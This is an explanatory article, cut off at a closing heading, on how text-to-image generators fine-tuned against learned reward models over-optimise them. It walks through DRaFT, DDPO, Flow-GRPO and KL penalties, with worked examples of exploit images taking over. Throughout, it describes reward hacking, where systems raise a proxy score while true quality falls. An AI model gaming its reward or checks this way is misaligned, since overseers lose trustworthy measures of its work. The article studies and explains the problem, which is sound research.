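# Over-optimisation against image reward models, and how regional constraints limit it

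## How image generators are trained against a learned quality score

Text-to-image generators are neural networks that turn a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Developers first train them on very large collections of captioned images. Many developers then fine-tune them, training them again more briefly to raise the score that another network, the reward model, gives their pictures. The reward model predicts how people would judge an image. This fine-tuning is good at raising the score. The pictures sometimes improve too, but sometimes they change in unintended ways or get worse.

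In *Focus-N-Fix*, Xing, Saha and colleagues (2025) prompted Stable Diffusion v1.4, a widely used open generator, with "A stop sign out in the middle of nowhere". The lettering on the sign came out distorted, and a reward model for visual faults (artefacts) gave the picture 0.66. After they fine-tuned the generator to raise that score, the same prompt produced a picture that scored 0.84 but was entirely different, though only the lettering had needed fixing. A variant of the fine-tuning that penalised changes outside the faulty area reached 0.92.

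### From noise to a picture

Stable Diffusion v1.4 is a diffusion model. Its developers originally trained a network to predict the random noise they had mixed into images in known amounts. To make a new picture, the generator starts from pure noise. At each step, the network estimates the noise in the current image and the sampler removes part of it, then passes the result to the next step. Xing and colleagues used 50 steps.

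Many newer generators, Stable Diffusion 3.5 among them, use flow matching instead. Here the mixture of image and noise follows a straight line,

xₜ = (1 − t)·x₀ + t·x₁

where x₀ is an image, x₁ is noise and t runs from 0 to 1. The network learns the velocity along that line, x₁ − x₀, and the sampler starts at the noise end and follows the velocity back towards an image in small steps. Nothing random happens on the way: once the starting noise is fixed, so is the path.

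Neither kind of generator has to work on pixels directly. *HERO* (2024), a paper on fine-tuning with human feedback, describes how Stable Diffusion denoises a latent, a compressed array of numbers representing the picture. A separate network, the decoder, then turns the finished latent into pixels.

If a sampler adds no noise of its own, the generator's weights, the prompt and the starting noise determine the picture. When two pictures share the same prompt and starting noise, any difference between them must come from the weights. If the sampler does add noise at each step, that noise must match too, which a shared random seed ensures. With different noise, two pictures of a stop sign would differ even if the weights were the same, so comparing them would not isolate the effect of training.

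Large changes like the one to the stop sign were normal after this kind of fine-tuning. Xing and colleagues compared pictures from before and after it across all their artefact test prompts. The average peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR, a pixel-level similarity measure in decibels, where higher means closer) was 15.4, which corresponds to a typical difference of about a sixth of the full brightness range at each pixel.

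### Where the score comes from

The 0.66 and the 0.84 came from a reward model trained on human ratings. For *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation*, Liang, He and colleagues (2023) had three annotators rate each of about 18,000 generated images on, among other things, how plausible it looked, using a five-point scale. They averaged the ratings, rescaled them to run from 0 to 1, and trained a network to predict the result. A score of 0.66 is about 3.6 points out of five, and 0.84 is about 4.4. On images it had not trained on, the network's predictions correlated with the human ratings at 0.69, compared with 0.50 for a standard image network. All three annotators gave the same score for only around a quarter of the images.

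More often, reward models learn from choices. An annotator sees two pictures made from the same prompt and picks the better one. Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *HPSv3*, give the usual formula for turning such choices into a score:

P(picture 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Here r₁ and r₂ are the network's scores for the two pictures, and training adjusts the network until the formula assigns high probability to the choices people made. If one picture scores one point higher than the other, the predicted probability that people prefer it is 73%. A two-point lead raises this to 88%. Only the difference matters, so a score of zero has no meaning in itself, and scores from different reward models are not directly comparable. HPSv3 gives each picture a mean score and a spread, to allow for frequent disagreement between annotators. Ma and colleagues collected 9 to 19 judgements per pair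 and report average agreement of 76.5%, compared with 59.9% in the dataset behind the previous version.

HPSv3 belongs to a family of preference scores that also includes PickScore, ImageReward and earlier versions of HPS (Human Preference Score). For PickScore, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (*Pick-a-Pic*, 2023) built a web application where people typed their own prompts and chose between two results, and gathered more than half a million choices. PickScore then predicted users' choices with 70.5% accuracy, compared with 68.0% for human experts. Random guessing got 56.8% under a scoring scheme that gives half points for ties. The experts, though, were friends and colleagues of the researchers and did not know what the users had in mind when they wrote their prompts.

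The ImageReward score is learned from annotators' rankings of several pictures for the same prompt. *ImageReward* (2023) compares two uses of the score. When the researchers generated 64 pictures per prompt and kept the one with the highest score, human evaluators preferred it to the unmodified generator's picture 73% of the time. When the researchers instead fine-tuned the generator on the score, evaluators preferred its pictures 58% of the time. The two procedures don't optimise the score equally hard, so this isn't a clean test, but it suggests that a reward can work better for choosing among pictures than for training the generator.

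The LAION aesthetics predictor, a simpler reward model, estimates how attractive people would find an image on a scale of 1 to 10. It was trained on 176,000 ratings, and many of the early experiments used it.

Other rewards check specific features of a picture instead of predicting taste. An object detector such as Grounding DINO finds the objects in the picture, and a rule turns the findings into a score. For prompts that ask for a number of objects, *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses 1 − |N − N*|/N*, where N* is the number requested and N the number found, so three dogs instead of four score 0.75. Its text-reading check compares the words in the picture with the words in the prompt and subtracts from 1 the share of characters that would need editing. A sign that reads STAP instead of STOP would also score 0.75, whatever the rest of the picture looked like.

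Vision-language models, which take in images and produce text, can also serve as judges. In an early version, from *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023), the model describes the image and a second program measures how similar the description is to the prompt. Later systems ask the model a question, such as whether the image matches the prompt, and use the probability of the answer as the score.

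All of these scores miss some flaws, many of them artefacts. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) tested whether scores ranked a clean image above one with visible faults in 202 pairs. Counting ties as half, ImageReward was right 68% of the time and HPS 53%, which is close to chance. Grounding DINO gave both images the same score in 143 of the pairs. Hong and colleagues built this set to make the case for their new artefact detector, so it may well be harder than average. However, Liang and colleagues had earlier found a similar problem with PickScore, whose correlation with plausibility on their rated images was 0.01. PickScore's makers meant it for comparing images of the same prompt, so a correlation across many prompts is somewhat unfair to it, but 0.01 is still very low for a score that so many people use to measure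 quality.

### Training on the score

There are two main ways to use a reward model in training. Direct reward fine-tuning, the method behind the stop sign's 0.84, treats the whole route from weights to score as one long calculation and differentiates it. Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, call their version DRaFT. It looks for the weights θ that maximise

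J(θ) = E[ r( sample(θ, c, z), c ) ]

where c is the prompt, z the starting noise, sample(θ, c, z) the finished picture and r the reward. E stands for the average over prompts and noise. The computer works out how the score would respond to a small change in each pixel, carries this back through the decoder to the latent and then through the denoising steps to the weights, and nudges the weights in the direction that raises the score.

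Going back through all 50 steps takes a lot of memory, and Clark and colleagues found that the gradients can explode. They therefore went back through only the last few steps, and got the most improvement for the computing time used from the last step alone. Xing and colleagues went back two steps. The stop sign suggests that such training can change more than fine detail, even though the early steps settle a picture's overall structure and the late ones refine it, as Liu, He and Li (2026) point out in *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*. A likely reason is that every step uses the same weights, so an adjustment calculated from the last steps also changes the early ones.

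Both teams train low-rank adapters (LoRA) rather than the whole network. The original weights W stay frozen, and each adapted layer gains the product of two small matrices, B and A, so its output for an input x becomes Wx + BAx. Training changes only B and A, so scaling their product down moves the generator part of the way back to the original, and removing it restores the original.

Direct reward fine-tuning needs a reward that the computer can differentiate. The size of a file after JPEG compression, to take one reward that Black and colleagues tried, is just a number. Their method, DDPO (denoising diffusion policy optimisation), is a policy-gradient method, which is a form of reinforcement learning that works by trial and error. Each denoising step includes a little random noise, so the next state is a draw from a bell curve and its probability is easy to calculate. The weights then move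 along

∇J(θ) = E[ r(x₀, c) · Σₜ ∇ log p(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c; θ) ]

where x₀ is the finished picture, xₜ is the half-finished one with t steps to go, and p is the probability of the step that the generator actually took. Put less formally, the generator makes a batch of pictures, the reward model scores them, and training makes the steps behind the high-scoring ones more likely. In practice Black and colleagues first subtract the average score for the prompt and divide by the spread, so that steps behind below-average pictures become less likely.

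This flexibility makes training slower. On the LAION aesthetics score, DRaFT was more than 200 times faster than DDPO. The survey *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025) also reports that differentiable methods are clearly faster and often perform better in the end. But faster optimisation also leads to over-optimisation sooner. Clark and colleagues saw the pictures improve at first and then collapse into near-copies of one high-scoring image. Hong and colleagues mention a hypothesis from earlier work that direct methods are more prone to this kind of failure because they have access to the reward's gradient.

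Flow-GRPO, by Liu, Liu and colleagues, brought the policy-gradient approach to flow models. GRPO, or group relative policy optimisation, comes from the training of language models. For each prompt the generator draws a group of pictures, and picture i gets an advantage

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

where Rᵢ is its reward. Training makes the steps behind a picture more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Take four pictures with scores of 0.6, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.8. Their advantages are about −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. Scores of 0.69, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.71 would give exactly the same advantages, so a difference that is mostly noise in the reward model can push as hard as a real one.

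Flow models were harder to train this way because their sampling is deterministic, which leaves no choices to reinforce. Liu, Liu and colleagues replaced it with a noisy process that keeps the same distribution of images at every moment. They also cut the sampling steps during training from 40 to 10 to save time, and penalised the model for drifting from its original version (a KL penalty). With a detector-based reward, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium went from 63% to 95% on GenEval, which tests whether pictures contain the right objects in the right numbers, colours and positions.

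In 2026, GRPO and its variants are the common choice in published research. Liu, He and Li count more than 200 papers in this line of work since mid-2025, covering video, image editing and 3D models as well as still images. The count is only weak evidence of what companies use in-house.

### What the score stands for, and what it leaves open

Training maximises a *proxy reward*, a number that stands in for *true quality*. True quality is how good people would find the picture if they looked carefully at all of it. No one can compute it during training, and a panel of human raters can only estimate it. *Over-optimisation* means raising the proxy reward past the point where true quality stops improving and starts to fall. Many image papers call this reward hacking, which Hong and colleagues define similarly, as a loss on the true objective that comes from optimising an imperfect proxy.

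Black and colleagues use the word over-optimisation a little differently. They apply it when a model reaches a high reward but moves too far from its original training distribution to be useful, so distance is part of their definition. The new picture of the stop sign is far from the old one, but it might still be useful to someone who only wanted a stop sign. It would not satisfy someone who liked the original scene and wanted the lettering repaired. Xing and colleagues count it as reward hacking, which is arguable. The label better fits another of their examples, a coffee mug with distorted text, where the fine-tuned generator removed the fault by leaving the text off.

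Distance is measured from the *reference model*, a frozen copy of the generator from before fine-tuning. With LoRA, it needs no extra storage because it is the same network without the adapters.

An *unconstrained region* is a part of the picture whose quality neither the reward nor any penalty protects. The word "unconstrained" causes confusion here, because it can mean that the prompt doesn't specify the region, that the reward doesn't measure it, or that no penalty covers it. These don't always go together:

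| Part of the picture | Does the prompt specify it? | Does the reward measure it? | Does a penalty cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene around the stop sign (artefact score, DRaFT) | Loosely: "the middle of nowhere" | Only for visible faults | No |
| Background behind an animal (small file size, DDPO) | No, the prompt only names the animal | Yes, but an empty background scores best | No |
| Everything except the words on a sign (text-reading check, Flow-GRPO) | No | No | Yes, a KL penalty on the whole image |

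Xing and colleagues use "unconstrained fine-tuning" to mean fine-tuning without a penalty. Their artefact score covers the scenery around the sign, so a badly distorted road would lower it. But a plausible desert and a plausible meadow can score the same, and nothing else in the objective favours the original scenery.

The file-size reward depends on every pixel, including those in the background. Black and colleagues found that a generator trained to make pictures that compress well removed the backgrounds and smoothed what was left. A reward can therefore depend on a region without protecting it, so the background counts as unconstrained here.

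Every prompt leaves most of the picture unspecified, and the generator fills it in using what it learned from its original training images. Fine-tuning changes the weights that store this knowledge, including knowledge that the reward doesn't measure.

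## Why a score that leaves something out can damage it

Optimising for a reward that ignores backgrounds often changes them. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's explanation that when a system optimises a function of many variables, but the objective depends on only some of them, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, they may strongly dislike the result.

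### The incomplete-attributes theorem

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) used a model to prove when optimising a score damages what it leaves out. In the model, the state of the world is a list of L numbers, called attributes. True value U and a cost C both increase whenever any attribute increases. Only states with C ≤ 0 are possible, so past some point more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute has a minimum value. An optimiser raises a proxy that depends on only J of the L attributes until the proxy is as high as possible. The proofs hold for any optimisation method.

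Their first theorem is that if the state settles, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its floor. If a missing attribute were still above its floor, lowering it slightly would free some of the budget, which the optimiser could use to raise an attribute in the proxy. The proxy would then rise, so it can't have been at its maximum.

This need not be a loss, since the attributes in the proxy may have gained more than the missing ones lost. A second theorem gives the conditions under which true value eventually falls below any given level. The first condition is that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. (Formally, for every u, the possible states with value of at least u must form a compact set.) The second is that at least one missing attribute has a low enough floor.

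Diminishing returns are one reason why the compactness condition might hold. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of attribute i as

(∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

or the extra value per unit of budget spent on it. If this shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows, then, with some technical conditions, the set is compact. Taking from a neglected attribute may pay at first, but later it costs more than it brings in.

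For example, suppose a picture has two attributes, foreground quality f and background quality b, that share a budget, f + b = 1. Its true value is √f + √b, but the score measures only f.

| Foreground f (the score) | Background b | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.34 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.41 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.34 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.09 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 |

At the start, a little extra budget adds twice as much true value in the foreground as in the background, so raising the score also raises true value. At f = 0.5, extra budget adds the same amount in either region. Beyond that point the score keeps rising while true value falls, and by f = 0.8 true value is back where it started. Moving the last hundredth of the budget to the foreground lowers true value by about 0.09, which is more than training gained between f = 0.2 and f = 0.5.

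The second theorem doesn't cover this example, because value here never drops below 1.0 on the budget line. Neth objects that the theorem's condition rules out any measure of value with a lower bound, even though a proxy can do harm when there is a limit to how bad things can get. A ruined picture, for example, is worthless but not infinitely bad. Neth also notes that floors can prevent harm by stopping the optimiser from taking any more.

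He proposes a different condition, Actual Balance. Some missing attribute must start above its floor, and every possible state with that attribute at its floor must be worse than the starting point. The example meets this condition because the starting value is 1.34 and no picture with b = 0 can exceed 1.0. Together with the first theorem, the condition implies that maximising f eventually leaves the picture worse than it was.

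A crude reward can harm a good generator but improve a poor one. If the original generator wastes much of its budget, with f and b both at 0.2, its pictures are worth 0.89. Raising f to 1 increases their value to 1.0, even if the background disappears.

Real training also doesn't have to follow the score completely. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, adapt an older result by the economists Holmström and Milgrom, who showed that people shift effort from tasks that are hard to measure to tasks that are easy to measure. In their version, a system behaves as if each quality had the weight

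λ·(weight in the score) + (1 − λ)·(true weight)

where λ runs from 0 to 1 and expresses how strongly the score drives behaviour. Qualities outside the score keep only the second term. Put into the two-attribute example, λ = 0.5 gives f = 0.8 and a true value of 1.34, exactly where training began. With λ = 0.9 the background is almost gone and value is 1.09.

### Random error is not enough

A noisy score would not produce this fall by itself. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work through the case where the score equals true quality X plus independent noise Z, both normally distributed. On average, each extra point of score then brings

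Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

points of true quality. If the two variances are equal, half of every gain is real and half is luck. That is disappointing, but true quality never goes down. Gao and colleagues did see it go down, in experiments on language models with a simulated judge. They put the fall mainly down to outputs unlike those the reward model had learned from, and compare this to the missing attributes in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model.

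Only a nearly perfect score would remove the problem altogether. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, summarise a 2022 result by Skalse and colleagues: apart from trivial cases, a proxy that nobody can over-optimise must rank all behaviours in the same order as true value does.

### The remedies and what they cost

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, in their model, it helps to hold the missing attributes at their starting values. If the proxy equals true value with those attributes held fixed, any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true value, so over-optimisation can't occur. A regional constraint applies the same idea to the part of the picture outside the target region.

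In the two-attribute example, this remedy is safe but useless if the generator starts with f = 0.2 and b = 0.8. The budget is then fully used, so f can't rise while b is held fixed, and the value can't reach 1.41. If the generator instead starts with f = 0.2 and b = 0.6, f can rise to 0.4 with b fixed, which raises the value from 1.22 to 1.41. So a regional constraint is most useful when the fault in the target region didn't result from a trade-off for a good background, as is probably the case with distorted lettering on a stop sign.

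Holding things fixed can also be wrong. One of the reviews that NeurIPS published with *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) gives the example of a growing tree. If the score leaves out the tree's height, a system that holds missing attributes fixed has to keep cutting the tree. Shadows and reflections cause a similar problem in still pictures. For example, an edit that removes a lamp ought to darken the wall behind it.

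The other remedy is to keep updating the proxy so that it always contains the most sensitive attributes. In the example, this means scoring the foreground until f = 0.5 and then stopping. The guarantee holds only if the optimiser never lowers a missing attribute without using the budget this frees, and works slowly enough for people to update the proxy in time. Combining both remedies is better still, because if the proxy always contains the most and the least sensitive attributes, and everything else stays fixed, the process converges to the best possible state.

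However, someone has to know the sensitivities. Neth and the NeurIPS reviewer both point out that this requires knowing the true value, which could then be used as the score. Neth suggests a less demanding rule, which is to optimise the best proxy available and stop when things get worse overall. This only requires people to look at the pictures from time to time, but it doesn't guarantee the best result, or even any improvement.

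### Whether pictures have a budget

The attributes of a picture share a limited budget mostly because the generator is limited. It has a finite number of weights, a LoRA adapter has far fewer, and training may not be able to improve one ability without disturbing another. The picture itself imposes fewer limits. The frame has a limited area, so a larger subject leaves less room for scenery, but a picture can easily have both a good desert road and correct lettering on a sign.

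Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, give some evidence that rewards can conflict. They trained a generator only on CLIP, a network that measures how well a picture matches a text, and tracked other scores, including two for human preference, HPS and HP. After 200 steps, CLIP was up 3.4%, while HPS and HP had lost less than 0.1%. After 400 steps, CLIP was up 7.3%, but HPS was down 2.8% and HP 4.4%. Ba and colleagues explain that rewards can improve together while a generator is far from its limits, but near those limits one can often rise only if another falls.

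The numbers fit this account and resemble the two-attribute example. They don't establish that the generator had reached a limit, since training on CLIP alone doesn't search for pictures that do well on every score. With the method Ba and colleagues propose, 17% of pictures beat the baseline on all four scores, which suggests that the generator still had room to improve.

### Three routes to a worse background

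A shared budget is therefore only one possible explanation. Backgrounds can get worse because of a real trade-off, because the score doesn't measure them, or because it rewards false cues, and the remedy depends on the cause.

In a trade-off, plain backgrounds score higher because background detail interferes with something else the developer wants. The reward for small files is the clearest case, since every leaf and brick adds bytes. Object detector rewards probably work similarly, because four dogs are easier to find against a bare wall than in a crowded park. Generators trained on these rewards do produce simpler scenes.

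*PRDP* (2024) reports on training an image generator with DDPO and the LAION aesthetics predictor, which receives the picture but not the prompt, so its score leaves out whether the two match. The prompts were 45 names of common animals, and the generator came to make similar images for all of them. An attractive picture can also show the right animal, but if one kind of picture scores highest, a generator can't make it every time and also follow 45 different prompts.

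A score that barely depends on the background can damage it even when a higher score doesn't require a worse background. The same weights draw the foreground and the background, so changing them to raise the score through the foreground also alters the background. The original training adjusted those weights to produce plausible scenery, so an arbitrary change to them is more likely to do harm than good.

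GRPO adds a second source of drift. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *SGA-Flow-GRPO* that Flow-GRPO applies the same advantage to every patch of the picture, regardless of how much that patch contributed to the reward. If the picture with the best lettering happens to have a dull sky, training reinforces the dull sky too. Over enough pictures these accidents should mostly cancel out, but groups are small and training runs are finite, so some drift will remain.

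A false cue is something in the picture that raises the score but that people don't value. *Diffusion Fine-tuning with Rewarded Moment Matching Distillation* (2026) describes fine-tuning a generator to make pictures of bullfinches match the word "red" according to CLIP. One version of DRaFT coloured everything red. Another kept the content but added red shadows, cubic shapes and patchy textures.

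Recent preference models also respond to false cues. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) examines which labelled features of face pictures best predict HPSv3 scores, using a regression that drops predictors one by one as a penalty increases. Attractiveness remained up to a penalty of 0.63, while the next strongest predictor, wearing a hat, remained only up to 0.25. The link to attractiveness also held for real photographs, so differences in the quality of the synthetic images can't be the whole explanation. Annotators may well enjoy attractive faces, in which case the model learned their preference correctly, but an attractive face is still a poor reason to rate a picture higher.

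This could affect the rest of the scene. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) shows an image from a generator trained on HPSv3, which was prompted for a conical chef's hat hidden behind a spherical snowball. The generator added a person the prompt hadn't asked for, and the image still scored highly. The person's face may have raised the score, but this is a guess, as nobody seems to have scored the same image without it.

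That missing comparison is the obvious way to tell the three routes apart. Researchers could put the original background back around the new foreground in a picture from the fine-tuned generator, score the picture again, and ask people what they think of the change.

| Route | Score with the original background restored | People's judgement of the restored picture |
|---|---|---|
| Trade-off | Falls | Better background, but something they wanted is worse |
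| Indifference | Stays about the same | Better, with nothing lost |
| False cue | Falls | Better, with nothing lost |

The swap needs care, because a visible seam could lower the score by itself. It is also impossible when the whole layout has changed, as with the stop sign. In that case one can generate many pictures with the original generator and select the highest-scoring ones. No weights change, so the backgrounds can't have changed merely because the score ignores them. If the selected pictures have plainer backgrounds than average, something in the score is responsible.

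If raising the score required damaging the background, a regional constraint, which penalises changes outside the faulty area, should lower the score. The stop sign image instead scored higher with the penalty than without it. This suggests that the score does not depend on the background, though the evidence comes from a single image and a score designed to detect faults. A score may also damage what it leaves out in several ways during the same training run.

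### The objection that a whole-image reward includes the background

The theorem is about attributes that the proxy leaves out, and a whole-image reward arguably leaves out none. PickScore and HPSv3 depend on every pixel, and the people whose choices trained them saw the backgrounds too and presumably marked down the ugly ones. The theorem therefore doesn't literally apply to preference scores, because if a score rises with background quality, there is no reason for maximising it to push that quality to its minimum. This objection is much weaker for a text-reading check, which gives no credit for a good background.

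A score that depends on every pixel can still get the quality of the background wrong, for example by giving it too little weight. If the score in the two-attribute example were √f + 0.3·√b, which gives background quality 30% of its proper weight, maximising it would give b = 0.08 and a true value of 1.25. That is better than the 1.0 from ignoring the background, but worse than the 1.34 at the start. Wang and Huang's model also allows for neglect of qualities that the score measures but underweights.

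The score may also respond in the wrong direction. *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026), a paper on filling in missing parts of images, finds that PickScore tends to be higher for dim lighting, muted colours and simple compositions with few details. HPSv2 has the opposite tendency, so at least one of them must reward the wrong amount of background detail. A generator trained on HPSv2 produced pictures that were too bright, too intricate and unnaturally vivid.

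Actual faults are a more direct test. In the 202 pairs that Hong and colleagues used, two scores did worse than chance. An aesthetics predictor gave the faulty image the higher score in 118 pairs, and MANIQA, an image-quality score, did so in 122. This is only indirect evidence about backgrounds, because most of the faults they describe are misshapen objects. But a score that doesn't penalise an extra limb in the foreground is unlikely to penalise a warped fence behind it.

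Yang and colleagues found that reward gradients are often largest in regions unrelated to the prompt. This shows that changes to the background affect the score, but it doesn't show that they improve the image. Judges that reason in words have a similar problem. According to *SpatialReward* (2026), the image-editing judge EditScore often spreads its attention over the picture and makes errors about what it contains. The paper presents a competing judge, so its selection of examples may be biased against EditScore.

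More data helps with some of this but doesn't guarantee that the score reflects every quality. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a reward model trained on around 5 million pairwise votes on pictures from more than 100 generators. The model captures overall quality, composition and aesthetics, but doesn't explicitly check whether a picture follows the prompt. The developers therefore combine it with separate scores for requested content and unwanted additions, and with a penalty for kinds of reward hacking they have already observed. They also randomly vary the brightness, contrast and saturation of the reward model's training images to make it less sensitive to superficial cues. Each of these measures addresses a gap or a false cue that somebody had already noticed.

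## The argument for staying near the reference model

A penalty for moving away from the reference model can protect even against flaws in the score that nobody has noticed. The argument is that a reward model is reliable only on pictures like those in its training data, and that the reference model produces such pictures. A generator that stays close to the reference model should therefore keep making pictures that the reward model can score reliably.

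A generator should stay near the reference model because reward models are accurate only over a limited range of outputs. This argument comes from work on language models, where *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) gives it as one of two reasons for penalising departure from the reference model. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) applies it to images, arguing that fine-tuning can quickly take a generator outside the range where preference models such as ImageReward and HPSv3 are accurate.

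Both premises are only roughly true. The pictures that annotators judged often came from other generators, so the reference model may already make some that are unlike the reward model's training data. A text-reading check needs a slightly different argument, because it doesn't measure the background no matter which generator made the picture. But the reference model draws decent backgrounds, so among its pictures better lettering rarely comes with a ruined scene. Staying close to the reference model should keep that combination rare.

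### The best distribution under a penalty

For a given prompt, let p₀(x) be the probability that the reference model produces picture x, and p(x) the probability that the fine-tuned generator does. The KL divergence measures how far p has moved from p₀:

KL(p ‖ p₀) = Σ p(x) · log( p(x) / p₀(x) )

It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Training with a KL penalty maximises

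E[r(x)] − β · KL(p ‖ p₀)

where r is the reward and β sets the price of drifting.

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) derives the best possible p line by line. Since r = β · log e^(r/β), the reward can go inside the logarithm, and the objective becomes

−β · Σ p(x) · log( p(x) / (p₀(x) · e^(r(x)/β)) )

The products p₀(x) · e^(r(x)/β) don't add up to 1, but dividing them by their sum Z gives a proper distribution:

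p*(x) = p₀(x) · e^(r(x)/β) / Z

In terms of p*, the objective is

β · log Z − β · KL(p ‖ p*)

Training can't change the first term. The second is zero when p equals p* and negative otherwise, so p* is the only optimum.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets this as updating a belief, where the reference model is the prior and e^(r/β) is the evidence from the reward. The paper also points out that without a penalty, the optimal generator produces only the highest-scoring output. This would be true even if the score matched human taste perfectly, so the penalty is also useful for preserving variety.

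### How a rare exploit takes over

Suppose that for some prompt the reference model makes three kinds of picture. Ordinary pictures have probability 0.9, a reward of 0 and a true quality of 0. Improved pictures have probability 0.0999, a reward of 1 and a true quality of 1. Exploit pictures, which the reward model scores too highly, have probability 0.0001, a reward of 3 and a true quality of −1.

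At β = 1, the products are 0.9 for ordinary images, 0.0999 · e ≈ 0.272 for improved images and 0.0001 · e³ ≈ 0.002 for the exploit. Dividing by their sum, 1.174, gives the exploit 0.2% of the probability. At β = 0.25, the products are 0.9, 0.0999 · e⁴ ≈ 5.5 and 0.0001 · e¹² ≈ 16.3, and the exploit's share is 72%.

| β | Ordinary | Improved | Exploit | Average reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
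| Reference model | 90% | 10% | 0.01% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 77% | 23% | 0.2% | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 54% | 44% | 2.4% | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| 0.4 | 39% | 53% | 7.9% | 0.77 | 0.45 |
| 0.3 | 15% | 47% | 37% | 1.59 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 4% | 24% | 72% | 2.40 | −0.48 |

The reward rises throughout the table. True quality peaks near β = 0.4 and is back at its starting value by β = 0.3, so setting β a little too low can undo all the quality gained in training.

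He and colleagues give a formula that explains why the change is so abrupt. For any two pictures a and b,

p*(a) / p*(b) = ( p₀(a) / p₀(b) ) · e^((r(a) − r(b)) / β)

The exploit's rarity under the reference model lowers its odds by a fixed factor, but those odds grow exponentially with its lead in reward. Exploits outnumber improved images when β is below about 0.29. If exploits were ten times rarer under the reference model, this threshold would only drop to 0.22.

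*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka et al., 2026) analyses a similar case for language models, in which a judge overrates a few rare outputs. The judge looks accurate on samples from the original model because those outputs hardly ever appear. In the example above, the correlation between reward and true quality across the reference model's pictures is 0.99. Having people check more of these pictures would reveal little, since only one in 10,000 is an exploit. Dandapanthula and colleagues therefore have experts label outputs drawn from a distribution that gives more weight to those optimisation might favour.

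Some methods, including the one He and colleagues propose, periodically replace the reference model with a recent copy of the generator so that the penalty doesn't hold back progress. But each replacement lets training multiply the probabilities by e^(r/β) again. As *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out, k rounds with a penalty of β have the same optimum as one round with β/k. Four rounds at β = 1 would therefore end with 72% exploits, compared with 0.2% after one round. In that paper's experiments, however, resetting the reference led to higher true reward than a single round did, which the formula doesn't explain.

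The formula gives the best distribution, but real training may stop well short of it. A policy-gradient method that samples small groups of pictures might never sample an exploit with a probability of 0.0001. Direct reward fine-tuning doesn't have to sample one, because the reward's gradient can move the generator towards pictures it has never made.

### DPOK and the cost of a denoising step

*DPOK* (Fan, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) seems to have introduced the KL penalty to text-to-image reinforcement learning in May 2023, while Black and colleagues were independently working on DDPO. Fan and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v1.5 to raise its ImageReward score. They were concerned that a generator trained on the reward alone would overfit to it and lose more of its original skill than necessary. An earlier method, which trained on a fixed set of images weighted by reward, had often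 produced over-saturated results.

The penalty that keeps a language model near its reference model cannot be applied directly to a diffusion model, because it depends on the probability of the output. A language model's probability for a sentence is the product of its probabilities for each word. But a diffusion model can reach the same picture through countless sequences of half-finished images, and the picture's probability is the total over all of those sequences, which has no known formula.

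Fan and colleagues avoided this problem by proving an upper bound. If both models start from the same noise distribution and each denoising step depends only on the current image and the prompt, the KL divergence between the distributions of their finished pictures is at most the sum of the divergences at each step. Keeping that sum small therefore keeps the distribution of finished pictures close to the original model's.

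The divergence at a single step is easy to calculate. Each model predicts a mean for the next half-finished image, and the sampler adds noise with the same variance σ² in both cases. If μ is the fine-tuned model's mean and μ₀ the reference model's, the divergence is

‖μ − μ₀‖² / (2σ²)

The numerator is the squared difference between the means, summed over every position in the latent. Liu and colleagues use the same formula in Flow-GRPO, where it also equals the squared difference between the two models' velocities times a step-dependent factor. *Flow-DPPO* (2026) still gives the reward minus this summed penalty as the objective for fine-tuning flow models.

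To test the penalty, Fan and colleagues trained generators with and without it on the prompt "A green colored rabbit". Some pictures from the generator trained without it had over-saturated colours and unnatural shapes, while the generator trained with it scored well on both ImageReward and an aesthetics predictor. This evidence is weak because it comes from one prompt and 50 pictures per model. Later results are mixed. *iADD* (2026) finds that a penalty like DPOK's makes training more robust to reward hacking but limits performance, and *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) finds that the penalty mainly delays reward hacking.

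DPOK can still make large changes to a model's output. Given the prompt "Four roses", the original model tended to draw pictures related to whiskey, because Four Roses is a whiskey brand. After fine-tuning, the generator drew flowers, and its ImageReward score rose from −0.52 to 1.12.

### How much changes, and where

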